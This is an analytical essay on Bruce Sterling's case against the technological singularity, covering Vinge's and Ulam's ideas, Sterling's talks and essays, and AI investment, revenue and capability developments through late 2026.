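# Bruce Sterling's case against the singularity, and how it has fared

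## What the singularity is, and where Sterling argued against it

Bruce Sterling (born 1954) is an American science-fiction writer, journalist and critic. He helped found cyberpunk, the 1980s branch of science fiction about computer networks and the people who make their living from them, and edited the anthology *Mirrorshades* (1986), which brought the genre to a wider audience. Since 2004 he has argued, mostly in talks and short essays, against the technological singularity, the idea that technology will fairly soon produce minds greater than human ones and that nobody can foresee what will happen after that.

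### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, and has no value at zero. People usually trace the use of the word for human history to one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his dead friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept progressing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he did not elaborate on the idea or connect it to thinking machines. The sentence comes between a worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and a paragraph about von Neumann's sense of humour.

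Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, used the idea of the singularity in fiction and in a lecture in the early 1980s, but the version most people cite is *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. In it he observed that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling liked that phrase and has used it against Vinge at least twice to describe the world we actually got.

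Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems slowly because every experiment has to happen in the real world. People can run experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater mind would be faster still, and it could work on building an even greater mind, which would shorten the next step, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good had made the core of this argument in the 1960s. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

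Vinge saw four ways the singularity could come about. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might do so together, people might merge so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human minds would be easier than building artificial ones from scratch. His claim was therefore not only about AI, although nearly everyone who has argued about it since, including Sterling, has treated it that way.

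He also gave dates. He first predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Then, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he was more specific: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave no probability, and the dates cover only the arrival of that intelligence, with the upheaval to follow soon after. As of December 2026, the window has four years left.

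Sterling first attacked the idea in June 2004, half a year before Vinge's window opened. One of his points was that 2005 had nearly come and the world still made sense. That was consistent with Vinge's prediction, since Vinge would have been surprised by a singularity before 2005.

Vinge considered the opposite possibility in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. His slides include his neatest definition of the singularity. He wrote that, with technology, people may soon create, or become, creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and that events after that are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. A machine that beat every living mathematician and programmer but wrote mediocre novels would not meet this definition.

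Most of the talk concerned what people would see if the singularity failed to arrive. Vinge's leading explanation was that nobody would ever work out how to write the software, and he listed the symptoms:

- Writing software remains a job for software engineers.
- Projects meant to exploit ever more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it.
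- Demand for better chips falls, since no one can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down although physics has not stopped them.
- The promise of strong AI goes unfulfilled, and most people are not even surprised.

Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was. But he told the audience that he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future. The 1993 paper lists signs that would instead suggest the singularity was approaching: automation moving into higher and higher-level jobs, radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster, and a trigger that might surprise even the researchers responsible.

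Together, the two lists are a better yardstick than the word "singularity", and Sterling has reported on the first item. In January 2026, he wrote in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* that programmers who met Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, were declaring en masse that they had to stop being "software-typists" and become something more like designers. His account is hard to reconcile with an Age of Failed Dreams.

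### The talk of June 2004

Vinge gave his 2007 talk in a seminar series on long-term thinking where Sterling had spoken before him. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes thinking on the scale of centuries and millennia, runs the series. The singularity is an awkward subject for the foundation, because there is not much point in planning for the year 3000 if the world is going to become unrecognisable within a few decades. Vinge agreed that the singularity, as he defined it, makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. Sterling's *The Singularity*, which the foundation recorded at Fort Mason Center on 11 June 2004, was an attempt to restore the case for long-term thinking. He wanted both to treat runaway technology as a real threat that people might do something about and to dismantle the singularity as a fantasy, two aims that are in tension.

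Sterling called the singularity an end-of-history notion and said that, like most such notions, it was showing its age. He argued that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not, and water was running short. He also said that the idea had no business model and that its believers had not defined "intelligence", a word it relied on. He looked for earlier events of the same kind, including the atomic bomb, and guessed that people living after a singularity would find most of their lives banal. He also described several ways a society might slow a runaway technology. Despite his mockery, he had some sympathy for relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a line of research because it is too dangerous, and he gave a reason: "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about." He closed by discussing the loss of the future as something to look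 forward to, and said people needed to know that more would happen after whatever came next.

Almost everyone who quotes the talk is quoting a summary by Stewart Brand, the foundation's co-founder, in *Bruce Sterling* (2004), dated three days after the talk. Brand's summary contains many quotations, one of which can be checked. Sterling began with von Neumann, and the summary quotes a sentence about change becoming "mind-boggling" and escaping social control. Ulam's wording was different, so either Sterling or Brand was paraphrasing, and the exact wording of the other quotations may not be reliable.

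The catalogue entry for *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity* lists an audio recording of an hour and sixteen minutes, and ArtLung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling* includes a short passage that one listener transcribed. The passage doesn't overlap with anything Brand quoted, so it can't be used to check his wording, but it adds a point he left out. Sterling said that a singularity makes a great setting for a novel and very little sense otherwise. Because nobody can say what one would be like, a writer can use it to bend the plot in any direction, like the gods on the plains of Troy. Sterling was objecting, as a novelist, that the idea gives other novelists an excuse not to explain things.

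### The record since

Sterling's blog at *Wired*, "Beyond the Beyond", ran from October 2003 to May 2020, covering most of the years that followed, but it is a poorer source for his opinions than its length suggests. In his farewell note, which BLDGBLOG's *Beyond Beyond the Beyond* quotes at length, he said that the blog had no particular subject, that it was closer to a novelist's commonplace book than to journalism, and that he often had little to offer beyond a quip and a link. *WELL State of the World 2019 rocking right along* (2019), a typical post, consists of a link and a remark that readers should look at it because it was actually pretty interesting.

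The bigger problem is that the blog closed in May 2020, when generative AI was still a specialist interest. Generative AI systems are trained on large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kind. Image generators that anyone could use arrived in 2022, and at the end of November that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models (generative AI trained on text) famous. So the blog can show only what Sterling thought of the early systems. He was already lecturing on AI and art in March 2020, and the abstract of his *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes AI as a grab-bag of many technologies, some of them ready for the artist's studio.

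His arguments about the singularity itself are mostly on *Edge*, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. In 2013 the question was what people should worry about. Sterling's four-paragraph answer, on Edge (2013), is his bluntest statement on the subject. Twenty years after Vinge's paper, he wrote, "It's just not happening. All the symptoms are absent." Edge's *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013) reproduced a press comment that he seemed to be itching to start a fight among futurists. In 2015 the question was about machines that think, and he objected to the phrase. According to a summary on a book-notes site, Unearned Wisdom's *Bruce Sterling (What to think about machines that think)*, he suggested calling voice assistants such as Siri and Cortana "actress machines" instead.

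On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, Sterling lectured in Eindhoven on text-to-image generators. In the programme, TU Eindhoven's *AI for All* (2022), he describes himself as a "hardened skeptic" about artificial general intelligence but a big fan of neural nets and image generators, so he is not simply an opponent of AI. The wording of the lecture is reliable because the media theorist Geert Lovink published an authorised transcript, *Bruce Sterling on the Art of Text-to-Image Generative AI* (2023).

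Sterling wrote about chatbots in *Newsweek* the next summer. In *It's Here!* (2023), he compared the excitement to Mardi Gras and told readers to enjoy the carnival knowing that Lent was well on the way. The issue is dated 7 July, but the piece was online by the end of June. He has also kept lecturing. *The artistic merits of automated statistics*, Wheaton College's notice for a talk after ChatGPT's release, quotes him as saying that nobody in AI had predicted text-to-image generators.

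The longest-running source is the WELL, an online community that Brand helped start in 1985. Every January, Sterling and the writer Jon Lebkowsky hold a public conversation there on the state of the world, and anyone may join in. The threads are long and cover wars, elections and the weather. Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2024* (2024) reached 281 posts. Sterling's views on AI are therefore scattered across many posts, and other people's opinions are easy to mistake for his. The 2026 thread is the most useful so far. In it, Sterling reacts to coding tools and names a development in AI that he "didn't anticipate at all".

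### How to grade a man who is joking

Sterling exaggerates, and he rarely attaches a date or a probability to his claims. In a tweet reprinted in Boing Boing's *Cyberpunk legend Bruce Sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence* (2023), Rudy Rucker, another of the original cyberpunks, described Sterling's trademark move as explaining a very modern technology and then sneering at it. In the 2004 talk, Sterling praised Vinge by saying that for science fiction it is "more important to be fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". Isaac Morrison, a regular reader, told Sterling and Lebkowsky in January 2026 that their yearly conversation is always a recap and never a forecast, and that world-changing events tend to break out days after it ends.

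Readers therefore fill in the position for him. The forum post *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023* does so openly. Its writer "suspects" that Sterling thinks superhuman intelligence is possible but decades away and language models are a false dawn. That may well be right, but Sterling gave no timetable himself, so it would be unfair to judge him right or wrong by one.

So before anyone can grade a claim, they need to settle what a sensible listener would have taken Sterling to assert, leaving the joke aside, and what would count against it. As worded, the line about Lent can never fail, because even a slump in 2060 would satisfy it. But Lent starts the morning after Mardi Gras, so a fair reader would take him to mean that users and investors would lose their enthusiasm together, within a few years at most. It would count against him if money and users were still pouring in several years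 later, and a bad quarter for one company wouldn't be enough to support him.

The way Sterling argues leads to two further rules for judging his claims. First, a claim about the present is judged by the facts at the time, which for "all the symptoms are absent" means January 2013. But he also told readers they had no more reason to fret about an AI singularity than about a landing of Martian tripods. That is advice about the future, so it is judged by everything that has happened since. Second, his arguments have to address the singularity Vinge described. Brand introduced the 2004 talk with "the Singularity" as shorthand for technology speeding up in general, and a good criticism of that looser idea may not apply to superhuman intelligence.

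Each claim gets one of three verdicts. It held up if events to December 2026 bore out a fair reading of it, failed if they contradicted that reading, and is open if there is not yet enough evidence to decide. Some of the most interesting claims must stay open because Vinge's window runs to 2030.

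## The claim that a singularity has no business model

Sterling's economic objection is the easiest of his arguments to check, because it concerns who would spend money on what. Building a superhuman mind would be expensive, and Sterling could not see who would want one enough to pay for it.

Sterling made the point only in passing in 2004. According to Brand's summary, he thought the singularity had come to feel like a leftover of the 1990s dot-com bubble, when investors bought shares in internet companies that had no way of making money. The words "no business model" appear in the summary, but they may be Brand's. Sterling also teased believers for thinking they could skip the dull work of other movements, like raising funds and winning over voters, because they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph" and would soon be superhuman anyway.

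In January 2013 Sterling turned the jibe into an argument. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had done most to popularise the singularity, had just taken an engineering job at Google, and Sterling thought this counted against the idea. He wrote on Edge that Google was a "firmly commercial enterprise" and would not finance a cataclysm that ended the human era, and neither would anyone else. He argued that a singularity had no business model, that no major power group wanted to provoke one, and that "nobody who matters sees any reason to create one". He added that computer hardware was not accelerating exponentially "beyond all hope of control".

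Some readers thought this was common sense. Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "the Singularity"* is an extract from a press article by a self-described "perennial skeptic" of superhuman AI, who quoted most of the passage with approval. The headline was a joke about an absurd sum, but the physicist Max Tegmark had seriously proposed spending on that scale in the same round of answers. In Edge's *Life As We Know It*, he argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime would justify spending at least 1% of GDP on it. He wanted the money for studying the problem and deciding what to do, not for building anything.

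The fullest reply to Sterling is *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013), by the futurism writer George Dvorsky, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Dvorsky drew the opposite lesson from Kurzweil's new job. Google had hired Kurzweil to help build a rival to Siri, so it was already paying for the early stages. Dvorsky cited an AI researcher's estimate that moving web search from keywords to real answers was worth roughly a trillion dollars. He argued that armed forces would pay too, since the Pentagon would not let other countries get a head start, and that if neither business nor the military succeeded, curious scientists might.

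Dvorsky's more general point was that nobody has to set out to build a singularity. He expected one to grow out of useful, specialised systems that slowly passed beyond human understanding and control. He ended by quoting Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones*, who was "genuinely stonkered" by Sterling's claim. Drum wrote that if true AI never arrived, it would be because the technology was out of reach, and certainly not because nobody saw any money in it.

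### Who has paid

Sterling's forecast about Google soon failed. A year after the essay, Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build general-purpose AI. The Bank of England now estimates that six giant technology firms, including Google's parent, Alphabet, have a combined exposure of just over $4 trillion to the AI boom (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). That total includes existing debt, leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, so much of it is promised rather than already spent.

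Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The sum in the 2013 headline would cover about five months of that spending.

AI laboratories now advertise their ambition to bring about a singularity, although Sterling claimed that nobody who matters wants one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", and Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs the same year. Some of this is surely marketing, but a company that uses such terms to attract staff and investors must think the idea appeals to people who matter.

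Investors had their clearest chance to disagree on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If "no business model" meant that nobody would fund the attempt, the claim was clearly wrong.

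Sterling could reply that these investors were betting on a very profitable company in a familiar world, not on a singularity. Shares are only worth having if courts, currencies and dividends continue, so anyone who expected human affairs to become unrecognisable within a few years would have little use for them.

The lack of a business model is a good argument that nobody would pursue a singularity for profit, but it is weak evidence that one won't happen. In Vinge's account, greater-than-human intelligence leads to the upheaval whether or not its builders want one, and it may take them by surprise. Climate change had no business model either, but it happened as a by-product of things that people happily paid for.

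### The hardware runway

The remark about hardware was fair in January 2013. Chips were still improving, but on a schedule the industry had followed for decades, and clock speeds had stalled years before. Since then, companies have become willing to use far more hardware on a single model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, it doubles roughly every five months and grows about 3,000-fold in five years.

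That is an exponential, but it isn't beyond all hope of control, because much of the growth comes from buying more chips and not just better ones, and the supply of chips is growing more slowly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of new computing power grows 2.5 times, the runs' share of that supply doubles every year, which can't continue for long.

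Epoch AI similarly argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI computing power because others still hold most of it. Within a few years the two companies may hold a much larger share, and then they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Speeding up chip production further would take "dramatic economic changes", because the world is already spending nearly $1 trillion a year.

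Sterling described the hardware of 2013 correctly, but the reassurance he drew from it failed, because the symptom he said was missing appeared within the decade. He still had a point in mentioning hardware and business models together, since exponential growth in hardware lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

### Whether it pays

Raising money for a project is much easier than earning it back. Anthropic's accounts are public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took her figures from its filing with US regulators. OpenAI is still private, so Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relied on press reports of what it had told investors.

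| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

A margin of −109% means OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The adjustments usually leave out some costs. The revenue figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

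Anthropic comes closest to proving Sterling wrong. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice, along with $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge, recorded because its convertible notes had gained value.

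Anthropic's commitment to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, is more worrying. At the third quarter's rate, the company would take thirteen years to bring in that much revenue. It therefore has to keep growing quickly while prices in its market are falling. Its own price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second quarter and the third.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) collects several reports from early December. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation. However, a source told Forlini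 that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out of money.

The products are also more ordinary than the ambition to build superintelligence. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Anthropic won its corporate customers with coding tools, while OpenAI concentrated on a chatbot for consumers and in February began showing advertisements in it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI's good third quarter came from new models, steep price cuts and AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser. Customers bought the agents to automate office work.

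Dvorsky was right that there was money in AI but wrong about the products. He expected specialised systems for shop kiosks and household robots, but most of the revenue has come from general-purpose models. Still, the coding tools are an awkward example for anyone defending Sterling, because they may be both an ordinary product and the first step towards a singularity. Vinge's argument depends on minds that can help to build better minds, and a tool that writes software is useful to the people who write AI software.

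The best evidence on Sterling's side comes from financial regulators. In the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England's financial policy committee credited AI investment with supporting global growth. But it called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is over twice as much as last year and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

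It is therefore unclear whether the investment will pay off. One leading company roughly breaks even before it has met most of its commitments, and the other loses more than it earns. Sterling's comparison with the dot-com years may still hold for shareholders. It was always weaker as an argument about technology, because the internet survived the crash that ruined many investors. Some of the ideas that bankrupted companies around 2000, such as grocery delivery, later became ordinary businesses.

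### Carnival and Lent

By the summer of 2023 Sterling could no longer write that nobody was interested. In his *Newsweek* essay, he described "enthusiastic mobs of millions of new users" and now treated their enthusiasm as grounds for doubt. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, he compared AI with other crazes that spread through social media, such as the trade in NFTs, digital collectibles whose prices had collapsed the year before. He said AI differed because its builders had joined the crowd and were sharing code and business plans online, while mobs of volunteers put the systems together at fantastic speed. He called anyone who took part "just another boisterous drunk guy".

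He chose three monsters from the folklore of the craze. Roko's Basilisk is an imaginary future superintelligence that punishes people who did not help build it, although in Sterling's version it travels through time to kill anyone who gets in the way. The Shoggoth, named after the rebellious artificial servants in a 1931 novel by H. P. Lovecraft, stands for something vast and alien behind the friendly chatbot (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023, *Behold the AI Shoggoth*). The paperclip maximizer is an AI that keeps making paperclips until it has used up everything else. Techgnosis' *Burning Shore* traces it to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted servant does not know when to stop.

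Sterling thought that people who are "struck to the heart" by a new technology need such monsters to learn how to feel about it. That may well be true, but the fear could still be justified even if it is folklore. The forum writer who guessed that Sterling saw language models as a false dawn disagreed with that view, and thought people were now directly on course for AI that comprehensively surpasses human abilities.

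Three and a half years later, the picture of a street party no longer fits well. Companies sell the leading models and keep how they work secret. Models that anyone can download are not far behind, and Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months on one measure of hacking ability. But the best of these also comes from a company, the Chinese firm Z.ai. The comparison with NFTs was also weak because people bought NFTs hoping to resell them at a higher price, and that kind of market collapses when new buyers stop arriving. Businesses pay for AI because they use it, and their use has been growing.

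Sterling actually forecast a Lent, a loss of enthusiasm after the excitement about AI, and there are some signs of it. Many voters have turned against data centres, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12% on 4 December 2026, the day of the bad news about OpenAI's revenue. But Forlini also reported that Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day and 45% above their offer price. The forecast has failed in the sense that customers and investors have not lost heart together.

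A crash may still come, and it could be severe with so much borrowed money involved. But the forecast would be right only if the crash shrank the industry to roughly its size in mid-2023, so that people who had ignored AI since then had missed nothing of lasting importance.

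## The claim that machines would not think or create

Sterling's second objection, which doesn't depend on who pays, was that nobody had said clearly what a superhuman mind would be. For years he also thought machines couldn't do the things that might tempt people to call them minds.

### Dividing by zero

In 2004 Sterling called the singularity a paradox that came from "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term 'intelligence.'" He said people who don't define their terms find it "very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed." He thought intellectuals liked the idea because it flattered them: "if we smart guys were more like we already are, we'd be godlike."

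A simple example, which is not Sterling's, shows where the division by zero comes in. Let I stand for the intelligence of the best AI designer in the world, starting at 1, and suppose that a better designer makes faster progress on the next one. In the mildest version, the rate of progress is proportional to I:

dI/dt = kI

If k is 0.1 a year, then I = e^(0.1t), which reaches about 2.7 after ten years. It doubles every seven years or so and never becomes infinite. Now suppose the rate is proportional to the square of I, perhaps because a better designer has better ideas and also builds better tools for testing them:

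dI/dt = kI²

The solution is now I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so I doubles infinitely many times before year ten, when the denominator reaches zero.

| Year | Rate proportional to I | Rate proportional to I² | The I² case, marked as 1 − 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.9 |
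| 10 | 2.7 | infinite | 1 |

The last column supports Sterling. It scores the same machines in the same years as the column before it, but on a different scale. Both scales put the machines in the same order, and the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't determine which scale to use. The machines become infinitely intelligent on one scale, while on the other they improve by a steady 0.1 a year and nothing special happens in year ten. IQ doesn't settle the choice either, because an IQ score only expresses a person's rank among other people. Anyone who predicts infinite intelligence therefore has to explain the units first.

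But Vinge's definition requires only that minds surpass human ones, not that they reach infinity, so it is enough to rank them. If a machine that scores 2 is cleverer than any person, it is still cleverer after someone changes its score to 0.5. Both curves in the example pass 2 within seven years. Vinge also required superiority in every intellectual and creative respect, so he didn't need to combine different talents into a single score.

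Definitions can't settle how fast progress would be. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the rate might be proportional only to the square root of I, which gives a value of 2.25 after ten years. The argument from definitions held up against the infinite version of the singularity, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's.

### The impossible Bridlebot

Sterling used undefined terms too. In a 2006 conference talk, excerpted in the Walker Art Center's *Full text of Sterling talk at eTech*, he said that computers are not "smart" in any useful sense and don't "think" or "know" things. Denials like these need defined terms as much as predictions do, because otherwise no machine could count as evidence against them.

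In 1950, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, found a way to avoid defining thought. As Weblogsky's *Are computers intelligent?* explains, he asked instead whether machines could do what thinking beings do, which people can check. Sterling lectured on this approach at a symposium for the centenary of Turing's birth.

Sterling's most checkable answer is in "An Essay on the New Aesthetic", published on his *Wired* blog in April 2012. The New Aesthetic was the British writer James Bridle's name for a collection of images that showed how computers influence the way the world looks, such as satellite photographs and pixelated patterns on solid objects. According to Boing Boing's *Bruce Sterling's critique and love note to "the New Aesthetic"* (2012), Sterling wrote the essay after a South by Southwest festival panel on the subject.

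Sterling was fond of the movement but disliked its talk of machines as companions with their own way of seeing. He wrote that machines are never our friends, and that as art critics "they suck even worse than they do at running our economy". If machine vision really were a pal, he argued, nobody would need Bridle, because an "infallible Bridlebot", a sort of visual search engine, "could generate as much aesthetics as we want". Sterling was sure that this was as impossible as AI itself, which he called "a failed twentieth-century research campaign, reduced to a sci-fi conceit".

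Sterling thought machines lacked a point of view, but he accepted that they could make new kinds of pictures. In June 2012, in Boing Boing's *David Cox interviews Bruce Sterling about the significance, lifecycle and future*, he said that machine-generated imagery unlike anything before it was "all over the place". A reader who commented on Infovore (2012) understood him the same way. Another writer had described the New Aesthetic as an attempt to visualise how digital objects "imagine us", and the reader replied that one of Sterling's main points was that they don't.

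The claim failed even on this narrower reading. That autumn, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and revived the research campaign that Sterling had pronounced dead. In the following decade, *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2023) observed that millions of people were making AI images and posting them online. A current model can look through a collection like Bridle's, describe what the pictures have in common and produce hundreds more in the same style. It can make mistakes, and Sterling could fairly point out that Bridle noticed the theme first. But Sterling had ruled out aesthetics on demand, which consumers can now buy cheaply.

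In his January 2013 answer on Edge, Sterling added, "We're no closer to 'self-aware' machines than we were in the remote 1960s." He wrote, accurately, that phones connected to the cloud had little in common with the "minds on nonbiological substrates" that people had imagined in the 1990s.

In his 2015 Edge answer, Sterling again objected to the word "intelligence". According to the summary on Unearned Wisdom, he argued that real intelligence has a gender because human brains do, and asked whether anyone could mechanise gender too. He therefore called voice assistants "actress machines", which suggests a performance with no thinker behind it. The name also fits later chatbots fairly well, since their makers train them to play a helpful character. Eight years later, a contributor to the discussion of *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023* expected Sterling to hold much the same view, and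 agreed that arguing about whether a system is intelligent obscures much else about it.

The comparison is weak because some performances accomplish the task they imitate. For example, an actress who played a doctor and kept diagnosing her patients correctly would be practising medicine.

### The stupider, the better

By 2017 Sterling could imagine a machine that was a great artist, provided that it didn't think. In his story *Robot in Roses*, published that year and set in 2187, a robotic wheelchair wanders from Japan to Italy after its owner's death, making mosaics out of pebbles and lattices out of twigs. Critics take turns following it but fail to explain it. One of them insists that no modern thinker would call it an artificial intelligence, since it is neither intelligent nor even alive. A story isn't a forecast, but this one separates making art from having a mind, which the 2012 essay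 had treated as equally impossible for machines. Sterling was less accurate about quantity, as his robot has produced only thirty-one catalogued works in eight years.

Machine art didn't impress Sterling at first. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, by the French group Obvious, for $432,500. Obvious had made it with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The group had downloaded the program and tweaked it. Sterling linked to an article about the craze that followed, and his comment in *Ian Bogost tackling generative adversarial art* (2019) began "It's not very good". He added that it was a sign of social health when the art scene wasted money on "goofy novelty pieces". By then he had stopped calling machine art impossible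 and was judging its quality.

When Sterling lectured in Eindhoven in November 2022, he was using image generators himself. "Generally speaking, the stupider artificial intelligence is, the better I like it!" he had told TU Eindhoven, and he brought pictures to explain why. *Debating the dark side of AI*, a report in the university magazine Cursor, describes a checkerboard full of errors, a labyrinth with no entrance and hands with four fingers in anatomically impossible positions. Sterling blamed the malformed hands on language, because people lack words for all the ways a hand can be held. The generator "doesn't draw; it generates", he said, and he called the process "automated statistics". He had also asked for a little boy happily eating glass shards for breakfast, and the generator produced the picture because it had no common sense or scruples to prevent it.

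Cursor does not quote Sterling on whether the results were art, although the title of his lecture's transcript includes "the Art of Text-to-Image Generative AI". His account of the process was broadly right, except that he said the pictures took shape pixel by pixel. Most generators of that year started from random noise and refined the whole image in many small steps. The lecture's account of what such systems would never manage soon became outdated. Newer generators are just as statistical as the old ones, but they usually get hands right.

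At first Sterling made little of ChatGPT, which was about to become the decade's largest innovation. On 2 January 2023, in *State of the World 2023*, his conversation with Lebkowsky, he wrote that he habitually looked for innovations and assumed they would change the world's situation. "That's not what happens in this decade," he wrote, and he admitted that he needed "better methods". Two posts later Lebkowsky put ChatGPT and image generators third on his list of the year's trends. Sterling mentioned the chatbot six days later, but only to joke that the perfect modern business would be to have ChatGPT write a proposal for a crypto token and then run off with the investors' money.

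Sterling had a more considered view by October 2024, when he spoke at Wheaton College. He said he often used machine translation, although it had "no understanding". He said text generators were not authors or poets, and their writing lacked the literary merit of a human being but had "the literary merits of something else". He found the image generators "as weird as a live trilobite". He thought the label "artificial intelligence" promised so much that it made these machines seem pathetic, and that people who called them automated statistics would be amazed at what they could do.

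### What he did not anticipate

Sterling made his clearest admission in his January 2026 conversation with Lebkowsky. He had expected populations to fall. "What I didn't anticipate at all", he wrote, was a world with "tsunamis of people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could hear, talk, see, translate, make jokes and psychoanalyse, and might even walk around and grip things. He suggested that they were a kind of putty for filling the cracks in a society where "there's nobody born next door".

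Sterling made two smaller admissions in the same week. He told the WELL that language models could write "quite a good" parody of him, although he still called the result slop, the common insult for careless, mass-produced machine output. When he reposted *Robot in Roses*, he remarked that technical developments were turning it into "a cultural relic".

Sterling conceded that he had not foreseen the range or number of AI systems, but not that they had minds. He called them "not remotely human" and said the trend was so strange that it felt like a collective hallucination from which people might someday wake up.

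He also kept the comparison to a parrot. During the January 2023 conversation, the media theorist Sandy Stone had reminded the others that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called language models "stochastic parrots", according to Sterling and Lebkowsky. The phrase means that a model strings words together according to how likely they are to follow one another, without understanding them. This is partly right about how companies build the models. They first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, but they then reward it for solving problems correctly, which is more than imitation.

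By late 2026 the parrot comparison no longer described the limits of what the models could do. They had helped to produce proofs that they could not have repeated from their training text, because nobody had written them before. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for doing so would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture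 about the distribution of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

If thinking means solving problems that the best human thinkers could not, machines now think. People who still deny this must mean something other than ability by "thinking".

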